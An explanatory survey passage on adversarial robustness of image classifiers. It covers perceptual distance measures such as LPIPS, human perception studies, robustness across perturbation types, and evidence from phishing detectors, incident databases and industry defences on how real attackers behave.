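### Neural networks as a measure of distance

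In 2018, Richard Zhang and colleagues proposed Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which compares two images by the features an image classifier has learned instead of by their pixels. A researcher passes both images through the network, records the outputs of every layer, and rescales them so that no layer dominates because of its size. The LPIPS distance is the L2 distance between the two resulting lists of numbers.

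Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, used LPIPS and SSIM to compare different kinds of attack. They reasoned that if people tolerate faint noise and small movements separately, they probably tolerate both together. Their attacks combined pixel changes of up to 8/255 with slight rotations, shifts and warps. The combinations caused more errors than any single kind of change, with no more distortion by these measures.

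*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) replaced the Lp ball with a perceptual threat model, in which the attacker may make any change to an image that people cannot perceive. Nobody can compute the set of such images exactly, so the paper approximated it by all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original.

The researchers first checked LPIPS against human judgement. Online participants saw two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether they were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, a rough indication of the background error. For each kind of attack, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The correlation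 was 0.94 when they computed LPIPS with AlexNet, an early image classifier.

The two tests differ, so this result need not contradict Sen and colleagues' finding that a network's outputs made a poor measure. LPIPS uses every layer, while Sen and colleagues used only the last. The correlation of 0.94 was also computed from averages over whole groups of images, with at most 21 groups. It shows that LPIPS can separate a conspicuous kind of attack from a subtle one, but not that two images at the same LPIPS distance are equally hard to tell from their originals, which is the condition Sen and colleagues tested.

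Laidlaw and colleagues then adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with an LPIPS ball in place of an Lp ball. They tested the models on four attacks they had not used in training: L-infinity at 8/255, L2 at 1, a spatial attack that warps the image, and a recolouring attack. "All four" is the share of images that a model classified correctly under all of these attacks. The last column shows accuracy under the researchers' strongest attack within an LPIPS ball.

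| Trained against | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| The worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| LPIPS, using the model itself | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
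| LPIPS, using AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

The model trained with AlexNet's distances did better on all four attacks together than a model trained on those attacks. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a fifth attack based on JPEG compression, the best LPIPS-trained model kept 32.5% accuracy against all five. Training against L2 gave 12.3%, and training against L-infinity gave 0.5%.

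Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by noting that noise, warping and recolouring have very different sizes in pixel norms even when people find them about equally visible, so an Lp ball containing all three would have to be huge. The LPIPS distances for these changes are similar, so an LPIPS ball of moderate size can contain them.

However, the AlexNet version was about 15 percentage points less accurate than L-infinity training on clean images, and about 20 points less accurate against L-infinity attacks at the standard budget. L-infinity training would therefore be better for a user who knew that attackers would make only L-infinity changes.

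LPIPS training also fell well short of robustness in its own threat model. The strongest LPIPS attack reduced the best model's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet subset, whereas L-infinity training kept accuracy at 49.0% at its intended budget. Laidlaw and colleagues present the attack as a useful stand-in for unforeseen attacks, and in their experiments the models that resisted it best also did best on the unfamiliar attacks.

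An LPIPS ball is also less convenient than an Lp ball in some ways. No simple formula gives the nearest permitted image, so the attacks rely on approximations. The distance depends on which network computes it, and when that network is the model being trained, the ball changes shape during training. Because the measure is a neural network, an attacker might also find visible changes that have a small LPIPS distance. The human study provides some reassurance about this, because it included two attacks designed to work within an LPIPS limit.

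Even an exact measure of visibility would leave out some threats. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude visible changes that do not alter the true class, such as a bright patch in one corner. Such a measure also would not identify an image's true label, which Tramèr and colleagues showed is as hard as perfect classification.

### Whether small perturbations influence people

In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues reported that images altered to fool several networks also misled people who had only a short time to look. Borji calls the results intriguing but objects that the changes were perceptible, the effects were small, and ordinary distortions such as blur might explain them. Sharif and colleagues also note that the changes were larger than those commonly used.

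The choice of answer options in an experiment can exaggerate how much people agree with a network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed people strange synthetic patterns that a network confidently labelled as familiar objects. Participants picked one of four labels, including the network's. They agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when those labels shared obvious features with the pattern, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Because most of this work used synthetic patterns, it is more a warning about method than evidence about small perturbations.

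*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) began with an experiment much like the 2018 one. Thirty-eight people saw images very briefly and chose between the true class and the class that the attack aimed for. At a budget of 32/255, they made more errors than with a control in which the same perturbation was upside down (an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points, 95% confidence interval). But errors were still somewhat higher when viewing time was unlimited, at 13.5% compared with 8.9%. The perturbation may therefore have hidden useful detail as well as suggesting another class.

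Three further experiments, with almost 400 people in each, used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255 and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, both might show an omelette, with one altered so that networks would call it a cat. Both pictures had the same original subject, so participants could not use it to choose between them.

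Participants favoured the version that the networks favoured. The confidence intervals for this bias were 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. In the last experiment, each version was altered towards a different class, and participants' preference changed with the class named in the question, which general damage to one of the pictures could not explain.

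The bias grew with the budget but was already measurable at 2/255, a quarter of the CIFAR-10 budget. In the last experiment, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time at that budget, while a network the attack had not been designed for did so 85.3% of the time. A two-point effect may be detectable only over thousands of choices. Participants made relatively few errors when asked to classify single images, even at 16/255, so the bias doesn't mean that they saw the wrong object.

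In one control, Veerabadran and colleagues compared an adversarial perturbation with its mirror image, each added to the same photograph. Mirroring moves the values around without changing their sizes, so the two perturbations have the same length in every Lp norm. Participants still found the photograph with the unmirrored perturbation more distorted, although a further check indicated that this difference did not explain their choices of class.

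Where a perturbation falls relative to the edges in a picture may be part of the reason. Another experiment compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of it directly. All the perturbations had a budget of 16/255. Those from self-attention networks followed the edges in the photographs more closely, and participants more often chose them as the closer match to the target class.

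## Whether robustness inside the ball is sufficient for security

Even if every image in the ball keeps its true label and a model classifies all of them correctly, an attacker could still fool the model with an image from outside the ball. This argument assumes that attackers can submit such images and that robustness inside the ball carries over only partly to images outside it.

Nothing stops an attacker from leaving the ball. A deployed classifier receives an altered image without the original, so the defender cannot measure the distance between them and reject the image if that distance is too large. Contest organisers can enforce a limit only because they have the originals. Whether attackers have a reason to leave the ball depends on their aims.

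The second premise, that robustness inside the ball is sufficient for security, has to be tested by experiment. Robust accuracy measures performance only inside the ball, and a defence can work perfectly there while giving no protection outside it. For example, rounding the pixels of an MNIST digit removes faint smudges but leaves a white line as bright as before.

### Large changes that leave the digit legible

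Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break inside its L-infinity ball of 0.3. They imagined an attacker trying to get an embarrassing picture of someone past a social media filter. This attacker can make any content-preserving change, meaning that the picture can look arbitrarily strange as long as the person is still recognisable. The equivalent requirement on MNIST is that the image still clearly shows the same digit.

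One attack altered only background pixels, which it could set to any value. A pixel counted as foreground if its brightness was above 0.7 or if it lay within two horizontal or vertical steps of such a pixel. The network's accuracy fell to 0%.

The other attack drew a line at a random angle across the image, submitted the result, and tried again if the network still gave the right answer. It found an error after a median of 6 queries. If all images were equally vulnerable, that would mean roughly one line in eight or nine caused an error. The attacker needs no access to the network's parameters, design or training data. A line can occasionally make one digit look like another, such as a 1 like a 7, so a few of these errors may be excusable. This objection applies less to the background attack, which leaves a margin around every stroke.

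A bigger ball would not have helped against the background attack, because its images were so far from the originals in every Lp norm that a ball large enough to contain them would also have contained images of other digits. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that better defences under the usual rules were unlikely to stop this attack.

A score of 0% shows that the defence was insufficient. Determining whether it helped or hurt requires a comparison with an undefended network.

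### Switching to another norm

Mądry and colleagues invited attacks on their robust network when they released it, but limited changes to 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. Their attack keeps a combination of the L1 and squared L2 distances small, which favours strong changes to a few pixels. They designed the altered images against three undefended networks, then submitted them to the robust one. Of 1,000 images, 39.9% fooled it at the mildest setting, with an average L1 distance of 19.2, and 94.5% did at a stronger setting, with an average of 34.3.

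Sharma and Chen judged from examples that the perturbed digits looked barely distorted, but no panel of raters checked the labels. The perturbations are about as large in L1 norm as the distance between some of the different digits that Goodfellow compared, so changes of this size can turn one digit into another.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, used much smaller changes and included an undefended network. They also tested their own defence, analysis by synthesis (ABS), which learns to generate images of each digit and picks the digit whose generator best reproduces the input. Binary ABS does the same after rounding the pixels. The table shows accuracy under the best of many attacks.

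| MNIST model | L-infinity 0.3 | L2 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Rounding pixels to 0 or 1 | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity 0.3 | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 39% | 82% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |

Adversarial training in the L-infinity ball made the network more robust to L2 changes but less robust to changes to a few pixels. Fooling the adversarially trained network took a median of 4 altered pixels, compared with 9 for the undefended one. These changes probably left most digits legible, since Tramèr and colleagues altered about 26 pixels on average when they tried to turn one digit into another, and succeeded with only 55% of the images.

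Schott and colleagues also found that the robust network, like an undefended one, could classify an unrecognisable pattern as a particular digit with more than 90% confidence. Such a pattern is not an altered version of an original image, so robustness inside the balls around test images does not address it.

The L2 result corrected an earlier, more favourable measurement. Mądry and colleagues had found that a typical change needed an L2 length above 5 to fool their network. Schott and colleagues reduced this to 1.4 with an attack that uses only the model's answers. The attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original for as long as the answer stays wrong.

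*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) traced the discrepancy to thresholds that the network learns. Brightening a black pixel has no effect below the threshold, so the gradient there is zero, and a gradient-based attack cannot detect that raising the pixel to 1 would have a large effect. Researchers call this gradient masking. This masking does not undermine the L-infinity result, because an attacker with a budget of 0.3 could not cross the threshold.

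### Moving the picture

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), including three of the five people behind the MNIST defence, studied much simpler changes in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. The attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction. They tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on every image and counted the model as wrong if any of them fooled it. They also measured accuracy with one combination chosen at random.

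| Dataset and training | Unchanged images | Random combination | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, L-infinity training made the network much more vulnerable, and shifts were responsible. When the attacker could only shift the digits, the ordinary network was 89.8% accurate and the L-infinity-trained one 34.1%. With rotations alone, the two were about equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training made little difference, and both networks failed on nearly every image.

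Trying ten random combinations of rotation and translation per image reduced the accuracy of both CIFAR-10 networks to about 20%. Gradient-based search was less effective, leaving the ordinary network at 62.7%, because the loss has many small peaks as a function of angle and position, and the search soon gets stuck on one. The errors persist even when no part of the image leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to keep the whole image in view, and the worst combination still reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 6.6%.

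### How far robustness carries over

Comparing how well robustness transfers between perturbation types requires comparable budgets, or a weak attack will look like successful transfer. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore used a range of sizes for each type. The smallest had to be mild enough that training against it barely affected ordinary accuracy. The largest had to either greatly reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained models or confuse people.

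"Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types" tested models trained on 100 ImageNet classes against 32 attacks of five types. Three types used the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. The fourth changed the values that JPEG compression uses to store a picture, and the fifth, called elastic, warped the picture smoothly.

Training against strong elastic changes generally raised accuracy against such changes but lowered it against all four other kinds. Compared with L-infinity training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks but higher accuracy against everything else. This held at every L-infinity budget for which L-infinity training helped at all. The L-infinity ball, although the most widely used, was therefore not the best one to train in when an attacker might use other changes.

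Laidlaw and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on the same kind of ImageNet subset, with budgets at which people found the attacks about equally visible.

| Trained against | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
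| Spatial | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% |

L-infinity training lowered clean accuracy but improved on the undefended model against each of the five attacks, so some robustness extends outside the ball. It also did better than L2 training against recolouring. But most of the gains were small, and an attacker who can choose the kind of change will not choose recolouring. The L-infinity model therefore kept only 0.5% accuracy against all five attacks together.

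### Changes that nobody designed

Cameras produce noisy, blurred and crooked pictures even without an attacker. Results so far are mixed on whether a model that resists the worst change in a ball also copes with this random damage.

In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, a random rotation and shift lowered the accuracy of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network by 32 percentage points and that of the robust network by 22. The robust network started 12 points lower, so it still finished slightly behind. On MNIST, the robust network lost more accuracy than the ordinary one.

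Schott and colleagues tested an undefended MNIST network and an adversarially trained one on two kinds of random noise. Both kept 96% accuracy under Gaussian noise (small random changes to every pixel) of L2 length up to 1.5. With random black and white specks, the undefended network typically gave a wrong answer once 44 pixels had changed, and the adversarially trained one after only about 14.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested models on two standard collections of images with simulated damage. Models trained within a ball defined by LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, lost less accuracy than models with ordinary adversarial training. This compares two kinds of robust training, so it doesn't show that either is better than no robust training.

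All these tests distort existing images. Photographs taken with another camera or in another country can differ in content as well as image quality, so results on simulated noise and rotation are weak evidence about these natural shifts.

### Training against several kinds of change

If a model is weak against rotations, a defender can add rotations to its training. Engstrom and colleagues did this by trying ten random rotations and shifts of each training image and training on the worst. They also had the finished model classify several randomly moved copies of each input and take a vote. Together, these measures raised accuracy against the worst combination of rotation and shift from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10, and from 26% to 98% on MNIST. An obvious reply to the whole argument, then, is to train against every important kind of change at once.

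Tramèr and Boneh showed that this can be impossible even in a simple case. Each of their inputs has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and many weak features that each lean only slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features. Each has an average of +0.02 when the label is +1 and −0.02 when it is −1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For an input labelled +1, two classifiers behave as follows:

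- One classifier uses only the strong feature. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.04 can lower it from 1 to 0.96, which changes nothing. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move it from +1 to −1.
- The other adds up the weak features. Their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so it has the right sign about 98% of the time. The L1 attacker can shift the sum by only 2. The L-infinity attacker lowers every feature by 0.04, which moves the average from +200 to −200.

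Tramèr and Boneh proved that, with these budgets, every classifier has an average error rate of at least 50% under the two attacks, no better than always giving the same answer. They add that real data are much more complicated, so the proof does not show that the same conflict is unavoidable for photographs.

They attacked each training image in several ways and trained on the most damaging result. On MNIST, they limited perturbations to 0.3 in L-infinity, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2. "All three" is the share of images that the model classified correctly under every attack.

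| MNIST model trained against | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| The worst of the three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Against an attacker who can choose the norm, joint training did far better than training on any single norm. If the norms did not conflict, though, one model could have reached 71.8%, the lowest of the three specialists' scores in their own norms. The jointly trained network fell short of this partly because of gradient masking. It again learned thresholds, so the gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks used in training missed weaknesses that gradient-free attacks later found.

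The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 was smaller. A model trained against both L-infinity changes of 4/255 and L1 changes of about 7.8 kept 61.1% accuracy against the worse of the two, compared with the 66.2% that would have been possible if the two kinds of robustness did not conflict. For L-infinity changes together with rotations and shifts, the model kept 65.7%, compared with a possible 71.0%.

Attackers can also mix the changes. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker use, say, 40% of the rotation and shift allowance and 60% of the noise allowance on the same image. This reduced the jointly trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, and its MNIST counterpart's from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing two Lp norms had a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear classifier, mixing two Lp norms doesn't help the attacker, because the best mixture never does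 better than using the whole allowance on the more effective norm.

Each additional kind of change also slows training, since attacking each image in four ways takes about four times as long as attacking it in one. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a faster method, choosing one attack at random for each training step. Their CIFAR-10 model was then only 0.7% accurate against an attacker who could choose among the four, compared with 21.4% for a model trained on the worst of the four for each image. On ImageNet, where only the random method was practical for them, accuracy was 0.9% against an attacker who could choose among five.

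These results date from 2019 and 2020 and may not reflect the best that joint training can do now. Robust accuracy within a single ball has risen considerably since then, and methods for several norms may have improved too. But a higher score would still measure robustness only to the kinds of changes the defender had listed. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on the worst of four attacks, and it kept 1.1% accuracy under their LPIPS attack, which was not one of the four.

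### Submitting images without changing them

Robustness to a specified set of changes does not protect a model from an attacker who submits unmodified images. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. They point out that every defence they surveyed is vulnerable to this, because each makes some errors on the test set.

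An attacker who submits ordinary images until the model misclassifies one needs 1/e attempts on average, where e is the model's error rate on those images. Adversarial training raised this rate from 4.8% to 12.7% in Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network, which cut the average number of attempts from about 21 to about 8. A defence that raises ordinary error makes this attack easier, even if it stops every attack inside its own ball.

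The attack requires no expertise. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of people fooling Not Hotdog, a popular phone app that checks whether a picture shows a hot dog. Some had photographed a granola bar or a traffic cone, and others had dressed a dachshund as a hot dog.

Robust training reduces ordinary accuracy less than it did in 2017. An attacker who submits unmodified test images until one is misclassified would need about 16 attempts against the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey, and 19 against the undefended model on the same leaderboard. If the attacker can also change each image by up to 8/255, the defended model fails on about one image in four and the undefended model fails on every image, so the defended model is clearly better against an attacker who can do both.

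### Goodfellow's dissent

Gilmer and colleagues argued that when a defender is unsure what attackers will do, a classifier that errs on a larger volume of possible inputs should only be easier to attack. They also held that designers should assume higher test error makes a system less secure. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed and set out his view in a separate subsection.

He thought that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. For security, it matters more whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them, and whether different models share them. Shared errors let an attacker prepare an attack on one model and use it on another. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered image for each original and perturbation budget. Together these images have zero volume in the space of possible inputs, yet most undefended models misclassify them, and an attacker can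 produce as many as needed.

An earlier result by Gilmer and others is consistent with Goodfellow's point. They built a model that erred on fewer than one in 100 million inputs from an artificial dataset. An attacker would almost never have found an error by submitting random inputs, but could reliably find one by searching near a given input.

Goodfellow wanted researchers to choose between models by estimating the conditions of actual use, including how often an attacker is present. If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, then

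overall accuracy = (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack.

The paper reproduces a graph of this kind for three models. One of them, trained with a variant of adversarial training, outperforms the undefended model only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

The same formula applies to the CIFAR-10 models above, assuming that the undefended ones get nothing right under attack. The 2017 network, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under attack, is a better choice than an undefended model only if attackers supply more than about 15% of the inputs. For the most robust model in the 2026 survey, with 93.6% and 75.28%, the threshold is about 1.5%.

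These thresholds hold only if attackers stay inside the ball. If attackers rotate the image or mark the background instead, accuracy under attack must be measured on those changes. If both models score 0% on that test, the undefended model is better at every value of p below 1 because its clean accuracy is higher.

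## Whether security requires robustness inside the ball

A classifier that fails on nearly every image in the ball could still be part of a secure system, if attackers never use such images or if something else in the system stops them. Critics of the Lp ball think this is the usual situation. They argue that most attackers don't have to hide a change from anyone who has seen the original, and that most have easier ways to get what they want. If both claims are true, a defence that removes every error inside the ball may leave attackers no worse off.

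The argument depends mostly on the second premise. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so the first premise alone doesn't make small changes harmless. But a sensible attacker picks the easiest method that works. If a small perturbation takes ten hours of work and cropping a logo takes one, defending against the perturbation still leaves an attack that takes one hour. The defence starts to matter when cropping stops working, or when software cuts the time for the perturbation to less than an hour.

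### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are able to submit.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
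| Non-suspicious | Any input that looks or sounds genuine to a person | An innocent-sounding advert that gives orders to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained | Any input that carries a certain payload | An image containing a spam advertisement |
| Unconstrained | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Only the first two attackers have to start from an input that someone else picked. A spammer composes the advertisement from scratch, so there is no original image to measure a distance from.

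The constraint on an attacker depends largely on who else will see the input. People who watch a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side, and they'll put up with odd cropping, a wide border or a re-filmed television screen. Pirates have used such tricks against real copyright filters. Someone banned from a building that has a face recognition camera but no guards can wear anything that fools the camera. If there are guards, the disguise has to get past them too, but it doesn't have to resemble the face underneath, because the guards don't know the banned people's faces.

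In 2018, Gilmer and four colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and did not find a compelling one. They granted that subtlety often helps, since it makes an attack easier to deny and may delay its discovery. But an attacker who cannot manage a subtle change may still succeed with an obvious one, or by starting from a different image. They called their scenarios sketches and allowed that a realistic case might turn up later.

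### The stop sign

Researchers often motivate work on defences with the example of a self-driving car that misreads a slightly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues compared this attack with knocking the sign over.

An attacker who wants to stop a car from reading a road sign correctly can knock the sign over, cover it with a bag, or paste a picture of a different sign on top. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against any model. To alter the sign subtly, the attacker has to compute a pattern and apply it to the metal, and the pattern may fail in different light, from different angles, after the car's software resizes the picture, or against the particular model in the car. Even in the best-known physical experiment, by Ivan Evtimov and colleagues, the alterations were conspicuous.

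Signs also blow over or go missing, and some pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs on them. A car has to stay safe in all these situations, so its designers cannot rely on the classifier alone.

The comparison somewhat understates the advantages of a subtle attack. Every driver can see a fallen sign, and somebody will probably put it back up, whereas an altered sign that people still read normally could stay in place for weeks and cause trouble only for automated cars. It might also make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit, which is worse than seeing no sign. An attacker who wanted to cause many crashes without attracting attention might therefore prefer it. But the pattern would only have to pass for dirt or graffiti among people who had never compared the sign with a clean one, so the attacker could make changes far larger than 8/255.

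Some attacks don't require a classification error. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which flat "phantom" figures made real cars stop. The cars behaved as intended, because their designers had given priority to anything shaped like a person. In another experiment, the attacker exploited the step that resizes images before classification, so that the resized picture showed something else. The classifier correctly labeled the picture it received.

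### What phishers do

A phishing page imitates the login page of a well-known company to steal passwords. If real attackers use small perturbations anywhere, phishing is a likely place to find them, because phishers control every pixel of their pages and some phishing detectors are image classifiers.

Apruzzese and colleagues studied one such detector, which a security company used to compare the logos and layout of web pages with those of genuine ones. It blocked or allowed a page when its confidence was high and sent the rest to human analysts. In July 2022, it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 of them to the analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these, about half, to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages they discarded were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

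They then worked out what had confused the detector in each of the 100.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or tiled forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
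| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tactics. For decades, phishers have used tricks like blurring and cropping to stop software from reading the text in an image. None of the tactics requires knowing the detector's parameters.

These results show that low-effort, visible tricks can confuse a commercial detector, but they are much weaker evidence of how rare gradient-based attacks are. The analysts' queue contained only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A strong perturbation might have made the detector confident that a page was harmless, and that page would never have entered the queue. The researchers also picked the 100 pages by eye, which favours tactics that people can see.

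Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be sure how the attackers had made these pages, since in practice only the attackers could tell them. In a talk the following year, the researchers answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Phishers have to deceive people as well as software. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including people with expertise in computing, while most participants easily recognised others as suspicious. Most of the pages the company had supplied were poorly made.

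Phishing is therefore a non-suspicious attack. The victim can compare the page only with a memory of the genuine one, so it can differ in many ways and still succeed. Many phishers evidently don't even try to avoid suspicion.

Later evidence from email also shows attackers getting past automated defences. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten months of phishing messages from five companies. Each message had passed every security layer before recipients reported it. Most came from small campaigns, which gave automated filters little data to learn from. The sample leaves out any message convincing enough that nobody reported it.

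### Incident reports and surveys

Public records of AI failures contain few attacks of the kind researchers study. The AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports by August 2022, but when Apruzzese and colleagues searched it, they found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A keyword search can miss cases described in other words. More importantly, people can't report attacks they don't notice, and a successful small perturbation is hard to notice.

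Companies may not be well placed to notice such attacks either. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews at 28 organisations, found that most security engineers could not detect or respond to attacks on machine learning systems. One analyst, who worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". The analyst may be right, but most of the industry was not equipped to check whether such attacks were already happening.

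Other surveys report similar findings. In its interviews, *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found evidence of semi-automated fraud against real systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a larger questionnaire study, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than others, but that companies might still benefit from monitoring them.

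Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave an economic explanation in 2022, which Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He said that the expensive part was building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious shared mark, rather than the optimisation behind an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when so many attacks of more common kinds already got through.

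Berlin's explanation depends on the cost of engineering. If AI coding tools make the software for these attacks much cheaper to build, the attacks could become worthwhile without any advance in the mathematics, and the danger would then be greater than evidence from 2022 suggests.

Most of the direct evidence does date from that period. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) again describes a gap between academic threats and practice, partly because researchers often study a model in isolation from the system around it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intrusions. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real cases and adds no new search for such cases.

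Academic research can't fill this gap by itself, because so little of it involves deployed systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 63% used image data and only 20% experimented on real machine learning systems. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had earlier said it was unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed vision systems.

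### Human review

An attack that fools a classifier achieves little if a person checks the result before it has any effect. One proposed attack alters a car's licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. Gilmer and colleagues objected that a misreading would only ensure that a person checked the photograph, and that anyone ticketed by mistake could challenge the ticket. A driver trying to avoid fines would do better with fake mud, a retractable cover or a clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, since these also defeat a human reviewer.

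Another proposed attack is to alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who later compared the cheque's image with the transaction would see the mismatch, and the bank would reverse the payment. A traditional forgery might pass the same comparison.

In both cases, a person protects the system by reading the image correctly. They can still do so after a tiny perturbation, but not when mud covers the plate or the amount is well forged. This protection lasts only while the organisation pays people to check the images, and human review is too slow for some decisions, such as whether a car should brake.

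### Query limits and account bans

Large online services handle far too many images for people to check them all. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, describe how Facebook protects itself against a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link. The spammer has to get past four layers:

1. The first looks for scripts and bots, and blocks anyone who sends many requests in a short time.
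2. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. The third looks for behaviour that differs from an ordinary user's, such as acting unusually fast.
4. The fourth examines the content itself, for instance with a nudity detector.

Research papers usually attack only the kind of model found in the fourth layer. Many of their black-box attacks need hundreds or thousands of outputs from the model, and Facebook's system hides most of that information from the attacker. A blocked user typically cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the response may be a ban, a removed post, a test for bots or nothing for a while. The system can also reduce the number of actions allowed to an account that looks suspicious, but not enough to block.

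These measures work less well against an attacker who needs only one attempt. Someone could prepare an image using a different model and post it once from a genuine account, hoping that both models make the same error. Little about the post would trigger the first three layers. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach the fourth layer to be small in scale and to come from real users, and the classifier is the main defence against these people.

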